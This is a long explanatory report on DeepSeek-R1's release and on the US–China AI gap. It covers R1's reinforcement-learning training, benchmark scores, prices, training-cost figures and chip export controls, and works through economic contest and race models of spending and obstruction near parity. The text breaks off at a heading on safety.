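# DeepSeek-R1 and the US–China AI Gap: Responses and Contest-Model Predictions

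## What DeepSeek released in January 2025 and what it claimed

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, a program that generates text, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It scored close to o1, the best model that the American company OpenAI then had on sale, and anyone could download it. Within days, investors, technology companies and governments took it as evidence that China had nearly caught up with the United States in artificial intelligence. Economists use contest models to predict what a leader and a follower do as they approach near-parity, the point at which either could plausibly lead next. In these models, rivals spend effort (money, staff time, machines) to raise their chance of winning a prize. R1 is a good test case because its release date is exact and the reaction was strong, although some of what people believed about R1 when they reacted was wrong.

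Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. High-Flyer owns and funds the company. It had been buying Nvidia chips in quantity since 2021, reportedly including 10,000 A100s before American restrictions stopped those sales.

R1 is an open-weight model. DeepSeek published its weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers adjusted during training, so that others could run and modify the model on their own machines. In *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, written at the Alan Turing Institute, Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) point out that R1 is not truly open source, because DeepSeek did not release the training data. According to the translated announcement in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, the licence did not restrict commercial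 use, and DeepSeek changed its terms of service to let customers train other models on R1's outputs, a practice called distillation.

R1 is also a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1 a few months earlier but hid the steps from users. DeepSeek showed the steps and, as the newsletter Understanding AI noted, published a detailed account of the training, which OpenAI had not done.

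### Chips and export controls

Training and running such models takes computing power (compute), nearly all of which comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip whose market Nvidia dominates. The US government had chosen to obstruct China by restricting its access to these chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China any chip that exceeded two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for the rate at which chips exchange data. The rules also covered advanced chipmaking tools. Nvidia's best products, the A100 and the H100, exceeded both thresholds, so the company designed a Chinese version, the H800, that exceeded only one. The research firm SemiAnalysis, as reposted in Climateer Invest's *From SemiAnalysis, January 31* (2025), says the H800 has the same computing power as the H100 but lower network bandwidth.

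In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange threshold and judged chips on processing performance alone, which brought the H800 under the restrictions. Nvidia then produced the H20, a much slower chip with plenty of memory, better suited to running models than to training them. By January 2025 the H20 was the only one of these chips that Chinese model developers could still buy, and SemiAnalysis counted over a million produced in nine months. In mid-January, days before R1 came out, the outgoing Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It extended licensing to most of the world and set quotas for countries outside a small group of allies, partly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Companies had until May to comply, so it did not affect R1.

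DeepSeek says it trained V3 and R1 on H800s, chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China between the October 2022 and October 2023 export rules. Critics of the export controls took this as proof that the controls had failed. Defenders replied that the loophole had since closed and that the gap would widen as American companies installed newer chips. Understanding AI described both positions in January 2025. R1 alone cannot show which side is right, because DeepSeek built it with hardware from before the 2023 rule.

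### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which appeared in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a network of 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for each token (a word or part of a word). The design, called mixture of experts, divides the network into many small sub-networks and routes each token to a few of them, so a very large model needs about as much computation to run as a much smaller one. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. It also stored many values in eight bits instead of sixteen, compressed the memory that the model keeps of earlier text, and arranged the work so that chips calculated while they waited for data from each other. That last measure matters for the export controls because Nvidia had built the H800 with slower communication between chips.

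All of this built on earlier work. Google had used mixture of experts for translation in 2020, and Mercer and colleagues trace several of V3's techniques through papers from 2024, including DeepSeek's own.

To turn V3 into a reasoning model DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries a task, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give the procedure. For each question the model produces 16 answers. A simple rule checks whether each answer is correct and in the right format, and the algorithm then compares each score with the average of its group:

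$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $A_i$, its advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The method needs no human-written example solutions and no second network to judge the first.

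DeepSeek first ran reinforcement learning on the V3 base model without any worked examples. Over 10,400 training steps, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils. Its answers grew longer as it trained. They were also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples at the start, then ran reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, including some 600,000 reasoning problems that an intermediate version had solved correctly, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The method works best where a machine can check the answer, as in mathematics and contest programming. DeepSeek did little of it for ordinary software engineering because the checks took too long.

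### Scores and prices at launch

In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) called R1 "on par with OpenAI-o1" in mathematics, code and reasoning. The table includes every test for which *DeepSeek-R1* lists a score for both models. Scores are percentages, except for Codeforces, which uses a chess-style rating.

| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
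| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces | Contest programming | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | Broad academic knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 92.2 | 90.2 |
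| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

Each model scores higher on five of the ten benchmarks. R1 never leads by more than 2.5 points, while o1 leads by 4 points on graduate science, 8 on code editing and 17 on obscure facts. The 2024 AIME had 30 problems, so R1's 0.6-point lead there is about a fifth of one problem. "On par" was a fair description of R1's results in mathematics and contest programming, but generous for general knowledge.

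DeepSeek also tested only its own model in this comparison. OpenAI's service is hard to reach from mainland China, so DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, and the two companies may have tested under different conditions. DeepSeek had filtered its training data to remove test questions but conceded that the filter could not catch paraphrases. Better evidence came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in a ranking adjusted for the length and formatting of answers.

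R1 stood out far more for its price than for its quality. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a Banca d'Italia paper, compares R1's prices with those of American models. S&P Global lists the same prices for o1 as Taboga does for o1-preview.

| Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.55 | 2.19 |
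| OpenAI o1 | 15.00 | 60.00 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.00 | 15.00 |

OpenAI charged about 27 times as much per token for o1 as DeepSeek did for R1. It charged four to five times as much for GPT-4o, but that ratio overstates R1's price advantage, because a reasoning model writes many more tokens to reach an answer than an ordinary chat model does. A seller can also set a low price by accepting a loss. But because R1's weights were public, any company with suitable chips could sell access to it, and as Taboga observes, this tied the price to the cost of renting hardware rather than to one seller's decision.

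### What the training-cost figures cover

The most widely repeated figure, $5.6 million, is for V3, not R1. It is the number of H800 chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The V3 figures below come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The R1 figures come from the supplement to the revised R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek made them public only when the paper went through peer review and appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025.

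| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1 total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

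The V3 report states that its total excludes earlier research and trial runs. The R1 total also excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments with a smaller model on A100s. Neither total includes salaries. Both use a notional rent of $2 rather than what DeepSeek paid for its machines. V3's main run used 2,048 chips for less than two months. Repeating it would require those chips, a team that already knew which design to use, and money for all the failed attempts.

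The figure was probably honest for what it claimed to cover. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* judged it implausible that the company had misreported the cost. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently applied general formulas for training compute to V3's published dimensions and got about 2.5 million GPU hours, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. This shows that the reported hours fit a model of that size and that amount of data, but not how many earlier runs there were.

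*DeepSeek Debates*, the SemiAnalysis newsletter of 31 January (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), looked at DeepSeek's total spending and became the usual source for a much higher number. In the passage that Climateer Invest reposted, SemiAnalysis put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. The firm based this estimate on its belief that DeepSeek had access to around 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, with more H20s on order, and it refers readers to its own commercial model of the chip market for details. DeepSeek had confirmed none of this. High-Flyer also used the machines for trading and research, so part of the sum is unrelated to language models. Alexandr Wang, founder of the American data company Scale AI, said he believed DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s; Mercer and colleagues record the claim but no evidence for it. Nvidia could not sell H100s to China without a licence, so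 any that DeepSeek used must have been obtained in breach of the controls or located in another country.

The $1.6 billion is nearly 300 times the $5.6 million, but both figures can be right because the first is the purchase price of all DeepSeek's computing hardware and the second is two months' rent on roughly a tenth of it. In late January, people often made the mistake of comparing that rent with the entire investment budgets of American companies.

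A fair comparison uses the final training run for each model. Taboga reports that Stanford's AI Index estimated the compute cost at $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. V3 cost between a fourteenth and a thirty-fourth as much, a smaller gap than the one-fiftieth that some accounts gave. Part of the gap comes from different hourly prices. Meta's model took around 30 million GPU hours, according to an industry estimate cited by Understanding AI. That is eleven times V3's total, but the dollar ratio is thirty to one because the Stanford figure implies nearly $6 an hour and DeepSeek assumed $2. GPT-4 was also almost two years old, and training costs for a given level of ability had been falling everywhere. Even so, V3 used only about a tenth of the chip time of a comparable open model, which is a large saving.

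On 29 January OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have distilled its models, that is, trained on their outputs without permission. DeepSeek's revised paper says that V3's training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books. It says some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that the company did not add such material on purpose. Outsiders could not verify either account at the time. The dispute also affects how to interpret DeepSeek's reported costs, because a follower that learns from the leader's outputs benefits from some of the leader's spending without paying for it. The follower's low costs are then weak evidence of what it would cost to move ahead.

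### From V3 to the end of January

Most of the dates below come from Mercer and colleagues, who wrote in the first days of February. The account of the closed-door meeting on 26 January comes from a translated record in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the view from China*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3. The technical report, dated 27 December, contains the $5.576 million figure. |
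| Mid-January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes its worldwide chip rule. |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1. The same day Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, releases Kimi k1.5 and reports 77.5% on the AIME. |
| 22 January | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, releases Doubao-1.5-pro, another cheap and capable model. |
| 24 January | R1 ties for first place on Chatbot Arena. |
| 25 January | A team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reproduces the R1-Zero effect in a small model with 8,000 mathematics problems. |
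| 25–26 January | More than a million people download DeepSeek's app over the weekend, and it passes ChatGPT on Apple's US chart. On the 26th dozens of Chinese researchers and investors meet to discuss R1. |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall by about 17%. |
| 29 January | OpenAI raises the charge of distillation. |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini, a small reasoning model. SemiAnalysis publishes its spending estimate. |

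The wider public became alarmed a week after R1's release. During that week, specialists tested the model, voted on it and began copying its method. The cost figure had already been in print for a month, but it was for an earlier model that few people outside the field had noticed, and it caused alarm only once R1 gave DeepSeek a product comparable to o1. R1's own training cost played no part in the January reaction because DeepSeek had not yet disclosed it.

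The release showed that the follower was closer to the leader than most people had thought, and that progress had become cheaper. These changes affect a contest differently. A smaller gap makes extra effort more likely to decide who wins. Cheaper progress lowers the cost of effort, and does so for both sides when the follower publishes its method and gives away the result. An American company that spent more after January 2025 might therefore have been responding to a closer rival, or buying more of something that had become cheaper. What should rivals do when they come close to parity, and did the United States and China do it, once the effect of cheaper progress is separated out?

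## What contest models predict about effort when rivals are close

Economists call a competition a contest only if the players cannot recover what they spend, win or lose. Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2020), in *Heterogeneity, Leveling the Playing Field, and Affirmative Action in Contests*, give job promotions, grant applications, market share and war as examples. AI development fits the definition loosely. OpenAI cannot recover what it spent training a model that a rival then beats, but the data centre keeps earning money.

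Most people expect a close race to make both sides try harder. Contest models turn that expectation into predictions about spending that can be tested against the figures. The models' predictions differ on some points, which affects what the events after January 2025 can prove.

### Spending in the Tullock contest

The economist Gordon Tullock published the best-known model in 1980. A leader and a follower each decide once how much to spend, $x_L$ and $x_F$, on winning a prize worth $V$. A dollar from the leader produces $a$ times as much effective effort as a dollar from the follower, because the leader has better chips, say, or more experienced staff. The leader's chance of winning is its share of all the effective effort:

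$$p_L = \frac{a\,x_L}{a\,x_L + x_F}$$

The rivals are at parity when $a$ is 1, and the gap widens as $a$ grows. Each side wants to maximise its expected winnings minus its spending, so it keeps adding dollars as long as the next one brings in more than a dollar of expected winnings. The leader stops where

$$\frac{V a\,x_F}{(a\,x_L + x_F)^2} = 1$$

and the follower stops where

$$\frac{V a\,x_L}{(a\,x_L + x_F)^2} = 1$$

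These conditions are identical except that $x_F$ and $x_L$ have changed places, so both can hold only if the two sides spend the same. Setting $x_L = x_F$ gives the formula that Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, list for this model:

$$x_L = x_F = V\,\frac{a}{(1+a)^2}$$

With a prize of 100, it produces the following figures.

| Leader's advantage, $a$ | Each side spends | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
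|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 50% | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 67% | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 80% | 64.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 91% | 82.6 | 0.8 |

When the gap is wide, neither side has much reason to spend. At $a$ = 10, the leader already has a 91% chance of winning, and an extra dollar from either side hardly changes that. Near parity, an extra dollar can decide the outcome, so both sides spend more. At exact parity, their combined spending equals half the value of the prize.

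Spending rises unevenly as the gap closes. It nearly doubles when $a$ falls from 10 to 4, but rises by only an eighth when $a$ falls from 2 to 1. The model therefore predicts a much stronger reaction when a distant follower becomes a serious one than when a serious follower draws level. The reaction it predicts to R1 in the United States depends on how far behind Americans thought China was just before the release.

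Both sides also spend the same amount at every gap. The leader wins more often only because its money goes further.

Chowdhury and colleagues note that the same formula can describe how two sides share a divisible prize, such as a market. They also describe a version that raises effort to a power $r$. The lower $r$ is, the less the result depends on effort and the more it depends on luck. Each side then spends $V r a^r/(1+a^r)^2$, which for $r$ = 0.5 is 12.5 at parity and 9.1 at $a$ = 10. If AI breakthroughs come mostly by luck, a near-tie should change spending much less than the table suggests.

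American companies also compete with each other, which a two-player formula leaves out. With $n$ equal players, each spends $V(n-1)/n^2$. If $V$ is 100, five equal players spend 16 each, or 80 in total. If a sixth joins, the total rises to 83.3, but each of the original five cuts its spending to 13.9. A Chinese company that enters a crowded race could therefore cause each American company to spend slightly less. The prediction of higher effort applies if the United States and China compete as two blocs, or if companies regard a Chinese rival as a different kind of threat from an American one.

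Drugov and Ryvkin challenge the common belief that inequality between players always discourages effort. They call the Tullock case, in which both sides' efforts peak at parity, a "knife-edge case". In most comparable models, a small move away from parity raises one side's effort and lowers the other's by about the same amount. In one of their examples, luck follows a uniform distribution and each unit of effort costs more than the one before. At parity, both players choose an effort of 1. If one has a 10% advantage in ability, its effort rises to 1.10 and the other's falls to 0.91, raising the total slightly to 2.01. The claim that both sides try harder as they draw level is therefore less secure than it appears from the Tullock formula.

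The economist Hirshleifer also questioned Tullock's formula, which depends on the ratio of the two efforts, because one based on the difference gives significantly different results. Under the ratio rule, spending $2 million against $1 million gives the same odds as spending $2 billion against $1 billion. Under the difference rule, the billion-dollar lead counts for far more. The ratio rule seems the better guess for AI, because developers usually have to multiply their computing power, rather than add a fixed amount, to get a noticeably better model.

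### When progress becomes cheaper

R1 revealed a closer follower and a cheaper method at the same time. The Tullock contest model can separate their effects.

Suppose the American side starts out four times as effective per dollar (an illustrative number), so each side spends 16. The leader then learns that the follower's costs have halved, so $a$ falls from 4 to 2 and each side's spending rises from 16 to 22.2. If the follower publishes its method and the leader adopts it, the leader's costs also halve, $a$ returns to 4, and each side's spending returns to 16.

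The table shows how much compute each side buys in these cases. One unit is the amount that originally cost the leader one dollar and the follower four dollars.

| Case | $a$ | Each side spends | Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Leader's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 4 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| Only the follower's costs halve | 2 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 67% |
| Both sides' costs halve | 4 | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 80% |

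When cheaper progress halves the price of compute for both the leader and the follower, each spends the same amount as before and gets twice as much compute. Spending depends on their prices per unit of compute, $c_L$ and $c_F$, only through the ratio $a = c_F/c_L$, which doesn't change when both prices halve. Competition leads each side to put its whole saving into more compute, because buying less while its rival buys more would weaken its position.

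DeepSeek published its method. In this model, any extra American spending that came only from DeepSeek's cost advantage should have ended by the time American companies had copied the technique. A permanent rise would require either a gap that stayed narrower after the copying or some other cause.

A larger prize is the most obvious other cause of higher spending. Spending is proportional to $V$, so if cheap AI attracts more customers and the prize grows from 100 to 150, each side's spending at $a$ = 4 rises from 16 to 24. That is close to the 22.2 that a narrower gap produces, so an observer could not distinguish the two causes from spending figures alone. But the leader's expected payoff falls from 64 to 44.4 when the gap narrows and rises to 96 when the prize grows. Investors should therefore have marked down the leading American companies if they thought R1 had brought China closer, and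 marked them up if they thought it had enlarged the market.

The prize $V$ also shrinks when the loser can copy the winner's work, because $V$ is the difference between the value of winning and the value of losing. If the loser keeps 30 out of 100, only 70 is at stake, and spending at $a = 4$ drops from 16 to 11.2. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, found the same tendency in a model of a research race, where firms put in less effort as imitation becomes more rewarding and the race turns into a waiting game. An open-weight release makes copying about as easy as it can be, so the free distribution of R1 gave both countries a reason to spend less as well as reasons to spend more.

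Spending also falls if only the leader finds a cheaper method. At $a$ = 4, halving only the leader's costs raises $a$ to 8 and lowers each side's spending to 9.9, because the follower then has little chance of winning. Spending therefore stays level or rises when cheaper progress benefits both sides or only the follower, which covers DeepSeek's case.

The effect on compute also depends on how the gap closes. If $a$ falls from 4 to 2 because the leader's costs have doubled, perhaps from a shortage of electricity, each side spends 22.2, the same as when the follower improves. But the leader then gets only 11.1 units of compute and the follower 5.6. Total compute falls from 20 units to 16.7, whereas it rises to 33.3 when the follower improves. Spending and compute can therefore move in opposite directions, so a change in one cannot be inferred from the other alone.

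### Raising the rival's costs

A leader can also improve its odds by making things harder for the follower, which contest theorists call sabotage. American export controls on chips are an example in this sense because they make computing power more expensive for Chinese developers.

The leader's expected payoff in the Tullock contest is its chance of winning, $a/(1+a)$, times the prize, minus its spending. This simplifies to

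$$V\,\frac{a^2}{(1+a)^2}$$

Doubling the follower's costs doubles $a$. The next table shows the leader's gain, split into the part from better odds and the part from lower spending. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| $a$ before and after | Leader's gain | From better odds | From lower spending | Each side's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 19.4 | 16.7 | 2.8 | 25.0 to 22.2 |
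| 4 to 8 | 15.0 | 8.9 | 6.1 | 16.0 to 9.9 |
| 10 to 20 | 8.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 8.3 to 4.5 |

A leader who is far ahead gains little from hindering its rival because it would probably win anyway. The same measure is worth more than twice as much near parity. The gain is largest when the leader is slightly ahead, reaching 20.3 when $a$ is about 1.4, and falls steadily as $a$ rises further.

Obstruction always has downsides for the leader: Nvidia loses sales to China, officials have to enforce the rules, and the other side may retaliate. If these downsides are equivalent to a loss of 10, obstruction is worthwhile at $a$ = 1 and at $a$ = 4, but not at $a$ = 10. A government that thinks the gap is closing should therefore become willing to accept downsides it would have rejected before.

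When the obstructing side is level or ahead, successful obstruction also lowers what both sides spend, because it widens the gap. If R1 led Washington to tighten the controls and the controls worked, the closer race would raise spending while the controls lowered it, so spending could stay flat even if both effects were present. Obstruction cuts the follower's compute more than its spending. Starting from parity, doubling the follower's costs cuts its spending from 25 to 22.2 and its compute from 25 units to 11.1.

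All these gains assume that the measure works. If the follower responds to a chip shortage by inventing a method that halves its costs, and the leader does not copy it, $a$ falls from 4 to 2 and the leader loses 19.6. Since success would gain the leader 15.0, it would need a better than 57% chance of success to come out ahead on average. Such a response is possible, since DeepSeek designed V3's training around the slower communication between H800 chips, though a company short of money would have had reasons to economise even without controls.

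A follower can obstruct the leader as well. If China doubled American costs starting from $a$ = 4, its expected payoff would rise by 7.1, from 4 to 11.1. Starting from $a$ = 10, it would gain only 2.0, so followers, too, gain more from obstruction when the gap is small. But when a follower is well behind, obstruction brings the rivals closer and so raises spending on both sides.

The figures assume that doubling a rival's costs is equally feasible at every gap, which may not be true. A leader that controls the whole supply of advanced chips can do more damage than one whose rival has begun to make its own. Substitution between areas also matters. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies players with different unit costs who fight several Tullock battles at once. This set-up would suit a rivalry over chips, models and applications better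 than a single battle does.

A different kind of model makes the opposite prediction about timing. Yotov et al. (2025) study a technologically advanced country that can pass dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, to a less advanced one. International institutions are too weak to protect either country's output, so both divide their resources between producing goods and arming. In this model, the leader is more likely to block the transfer when the initial gap is larger. The leader decides whether to share technology that would make its rival both richer and more dangerous, whereas rivals in the Tullock contest compete only for a prize of fixed size. Export controls have features of both situations, because they withhold a product that American companies would like to sell and make competing more expensive.

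### Races with more than one move

Tullock's players choose their effort once, but AI companies can see a rival's new model and change their plans. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) modelled a race in which luck affects progress and competitors respond to each other as it unfolds. Their main model is one-dimensional, so a step forward for one side is a step back for the other. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap shrinks. In a second, two-dimensional model, each competitor has its own distance to the finish, and the same results hold only under certain conditions.

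The leader works harder because its next step is worth more. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a position one step from the finish is worth 40, and a position two steps away is worth 10. The next step then gains 60 for a leader one step away and 30 for a rival two steps away. The leader's extra effort tends to widen its lead, so near-parity does not last. Doraszelski describes models of this type as having a short, intense battle early on, after which the winner finishes the project under little pressure.

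Several economists have reached similar results. In Rasmusen's model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder when they are even. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a continuous-time version of the Harris and Vickers model, allows players to differ from the start and finds a similar discouragement effect in some cases. However, *Racing with uncertainty*, a laboratory test of the same model, found only limited support for it.

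A version of the model for states is closer to the US–China case. Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, treats rivalry between great powers as a race for technological superiority, with the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s as an example. In the model in Koubi (1998), *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, countries devote more resources to developing weapons when they are at technological parity. The leader outspends the laggard, and both tend to increase their efforts when the laggard catches up. These results show that the argument extends from companies seeking profit to governments seeking security, but not that states have behaved this way.

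#### When the follower gives up

In some races even a tiny lead ends the competition. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms, one of which started research slightly earlier. Each firm pays a fixed cost for every month it spends on research, and its chance of making the discovery in any month rises with its experience. One firm alone would make a profit, but if both stayed in to the end, both would lose money.

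The firm that started later, the follower, quits at once, even though it might well have won if it had stayed in. The leader has more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable whatever the other firm does. After that the leader will never leave, and the follower will have to quit to avoid a loss. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything in the meantime. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small lead.

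The result depends on the follower being unable to get ahead in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues examine two ways it might get ahead. If the research passes through stages, a less experienced firm can finish a stage first by luck and jump ahead. It can also catch up unnoticed if firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay.

In their model of delayed information, effort can change abruptly with the gap between firms. In each period a firm can stand still, advance one step, or advance two steps at more than double the cost. For example, the prize might be 100, with one step costing 5, two steps costing 20, and the leader one step from the finish. If both firms cross the line in the same period, the one with more total progress wins, and a coin toss breaks ties.

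| Follower's position | Leader's average spending | Follower's average spending |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 20 | 20 |
| One step behind | 14 | 6 |
| Two or more steps behind | 5 | 0 |

When the firms are level, both sprint. A follower two steps behind cannot catch up, so it quits and the leader finishes at the slow pace. When the gap is one step, neither firm settles on a single choice. If the leader always went slowly, the follower would sprint and draw level. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit, and the leader would then do better to slow down. Each firm therefore chooses at random. The leader sprints 60% of the time, and the follower sprints 30% of the time and otherwise quits. Total spending falls from 40 when the firms are level to 20 at a one-step gap and 5 at a two-step gap.

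The United States and China only partly meet the model's conditions for one side to give up. The model assumes that the prize cannot cover the costs of two competitors who both stay to the end, but the world market for AI may well support more than one supplier. It also assumes that firms care only about profit, whereas a government may pay to stay in a race that its companies would abandon. China is therefore unlikely to withdraw because it is slightly behind. The prediction that rivals compete hard when they are nearly even is more useful here, since it does not require either side to quit.

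Leapfrogging is easier to imagine, because OpenAI opened something like a new stage when it introduced reasoning models in late 2024, and experience from the previous stage may have counted for less. But with R1, DeepSeek was catching up rather than leapfrogging, because OpenAI had already reached that stage with o1.

Followers who are losing may also change the kind of research they do. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models two players who can advance steadily or make a risky move. A follower who falls far enough behind drops out, but before that it gambles, even if the risky move brings less progress on average than the safe one. The leader ignores risky moves with poor returns. If the returns are moderately better than those of the safe move, the leader also gambles when the follower is close to dropping out, to push it out. Without risky moves, the model reduces to ε-preemption.

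In *Two Ways to the Top*, the choice of method depends on cost. The ordinary method costs a follower more the further behind it is, while a "crazy" method, which is less likely to succeed, costs the same at any gap. When the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy method, and a single success puts it in front. In both models, the lagging side becomes more willing to try something unusual. They therefore predict that Chinese companies that felt further behind made more unusual bets, and that near-parity made their research more conventional.

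#### When knowledge accumulates

Doraszelski objected to a feature that many of these models share: within a stage, a firm's past research has no effect on its chance of success today. In his model a firm's rate of discovery is

$$h = \lambda u + \gamma z^{\psi}$$

where $u$ is current effort and $z$ is the stock of knowledge from past effort, part of which the firm gradually forgets. The numbers $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much current effort and stored knowledge contribute. The exponent $\psi$ sets the returns to knowledge. If it is 1, each extra unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the rate of discovery, and if it is above 1, each unit adds more than the one before.

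When $\psi$ is 1, the results contradict Harris and Vickers. A firm with a large stock of knowledge may make the discovery even if it does little new work, so it can ease off. The follower always spends more than the leader, and for a given total of knowledge, their combined spending is lowest when they are level. In one simulation, the leader starts with one and a half times its long-run level of knowledge and the follower starts with none. The follower works harder throughout. It wins 14% of the races that end almost at once, and its share rises to 28% as the race goes on, so it narrows the gap but remains less likely to win.

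Doraszelski solved the model numerically for 1,458 combinations of assumptions, half with $\psi$ at 1 and half with it at 2. Much of the earlier pattern returns when $\psi$ is 2, which gives increasing returns. Total effort was highest at parity in 74% of those combinations, and the follower outspent the leader at every gap in only 13%. In his examples with $\psi$ at 1, a firm's response to a rival gaining knowledge depends on the prize. The firm cuts its effort if the prize is small and raises it if the prize is a hundred times larger.

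Doraszelski also cites studies of high-end computers and disk drives, in which firms that had fallen behind made more effort to catch up or were more likely to innovate. Another of his examples is the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read all human DNA, which had planned to finish in 2005. After the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998, the project moved its target to 2003 and sharply increased its pace, as Harris and Vickers would expect of a leader facing a new rival. By his account, Celera still finished a draft first, despite the project's greater resources. He describes the research on such races as sparse, and none of his examples involves two governments.

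Steinmetz (2008), in *Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation*, models firms that compete over a series of innovations instead of a single prize, and finds that the prediction depends on whether they accumulate knowledge from their research. The leader's effort grows with its lead if they don't, but shrinks if they do. Accumulated knowledge also makes the leader reduce its effort in Doraszelski's model, but in Steinmetz's this means that the leader works harder when its rival is close.

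An AI laboratory's know-how clearly builds up over time, so Doraszelski's model fits AI better than one in which past work counts for nothing. If better models also speed up research on the next ones, the returns to knowledge are increasing, and leaders should work hardest in a close race. If most of the know-how leaks to rivals through papers, open weights and departing staff, a leader cannot rely on its accumulated knowledge for long and has less reason to relax. Both possibilities would move the predictions back towards those of Harris and Vickers, but neither is certain enough to rule out a follower that works harder than the leader.

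### The four predictions on effort and obstruction

Models in which players also choose how careful to be supply two further predictions, about safety. The four that follow concern effort and obstruction.

1. Both sides raise their effort as the gap closes. American and Chinese spending on AI was already growing before R1, so growth alone would not confirm this. Spending would have to exceed what companies had planned before January 2025, or companies would have to bring releases forward. If the follower speeds up while the leader eases off, that supports Doraszelski's model.

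2. The leader works harder than the follower. This comes from Harris and Vickers, since in the Tullock contest the two sides spend equal amounts. American companies outspent Chinese ones before R1, and a continued difference could simply reflect a richer country with easier access to chips. Changes in effort after the news therefore provide a better test than totals do.

3. Cheaper progress does not cut total spending. If both sides can use the cheaper method, the money spent should hold steady and the compute it buys should rise. A fall in spending would suggest that the prize had shrunk, most likely because copying had become too easy.

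4. Obstruction is worth more near parity than far ahead. Washington should have become readier to pay for export controls once it believed that China was close, while Yotov and his co-authors would expect blocking to be more likely when the gap is large. The United States imposed its first broad chip controls in October 2022, well before R1, so the test is whether it tightened them after January 2025 and accepted higher costs to do so.

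## What contest models predict about safety and information when rivals are close

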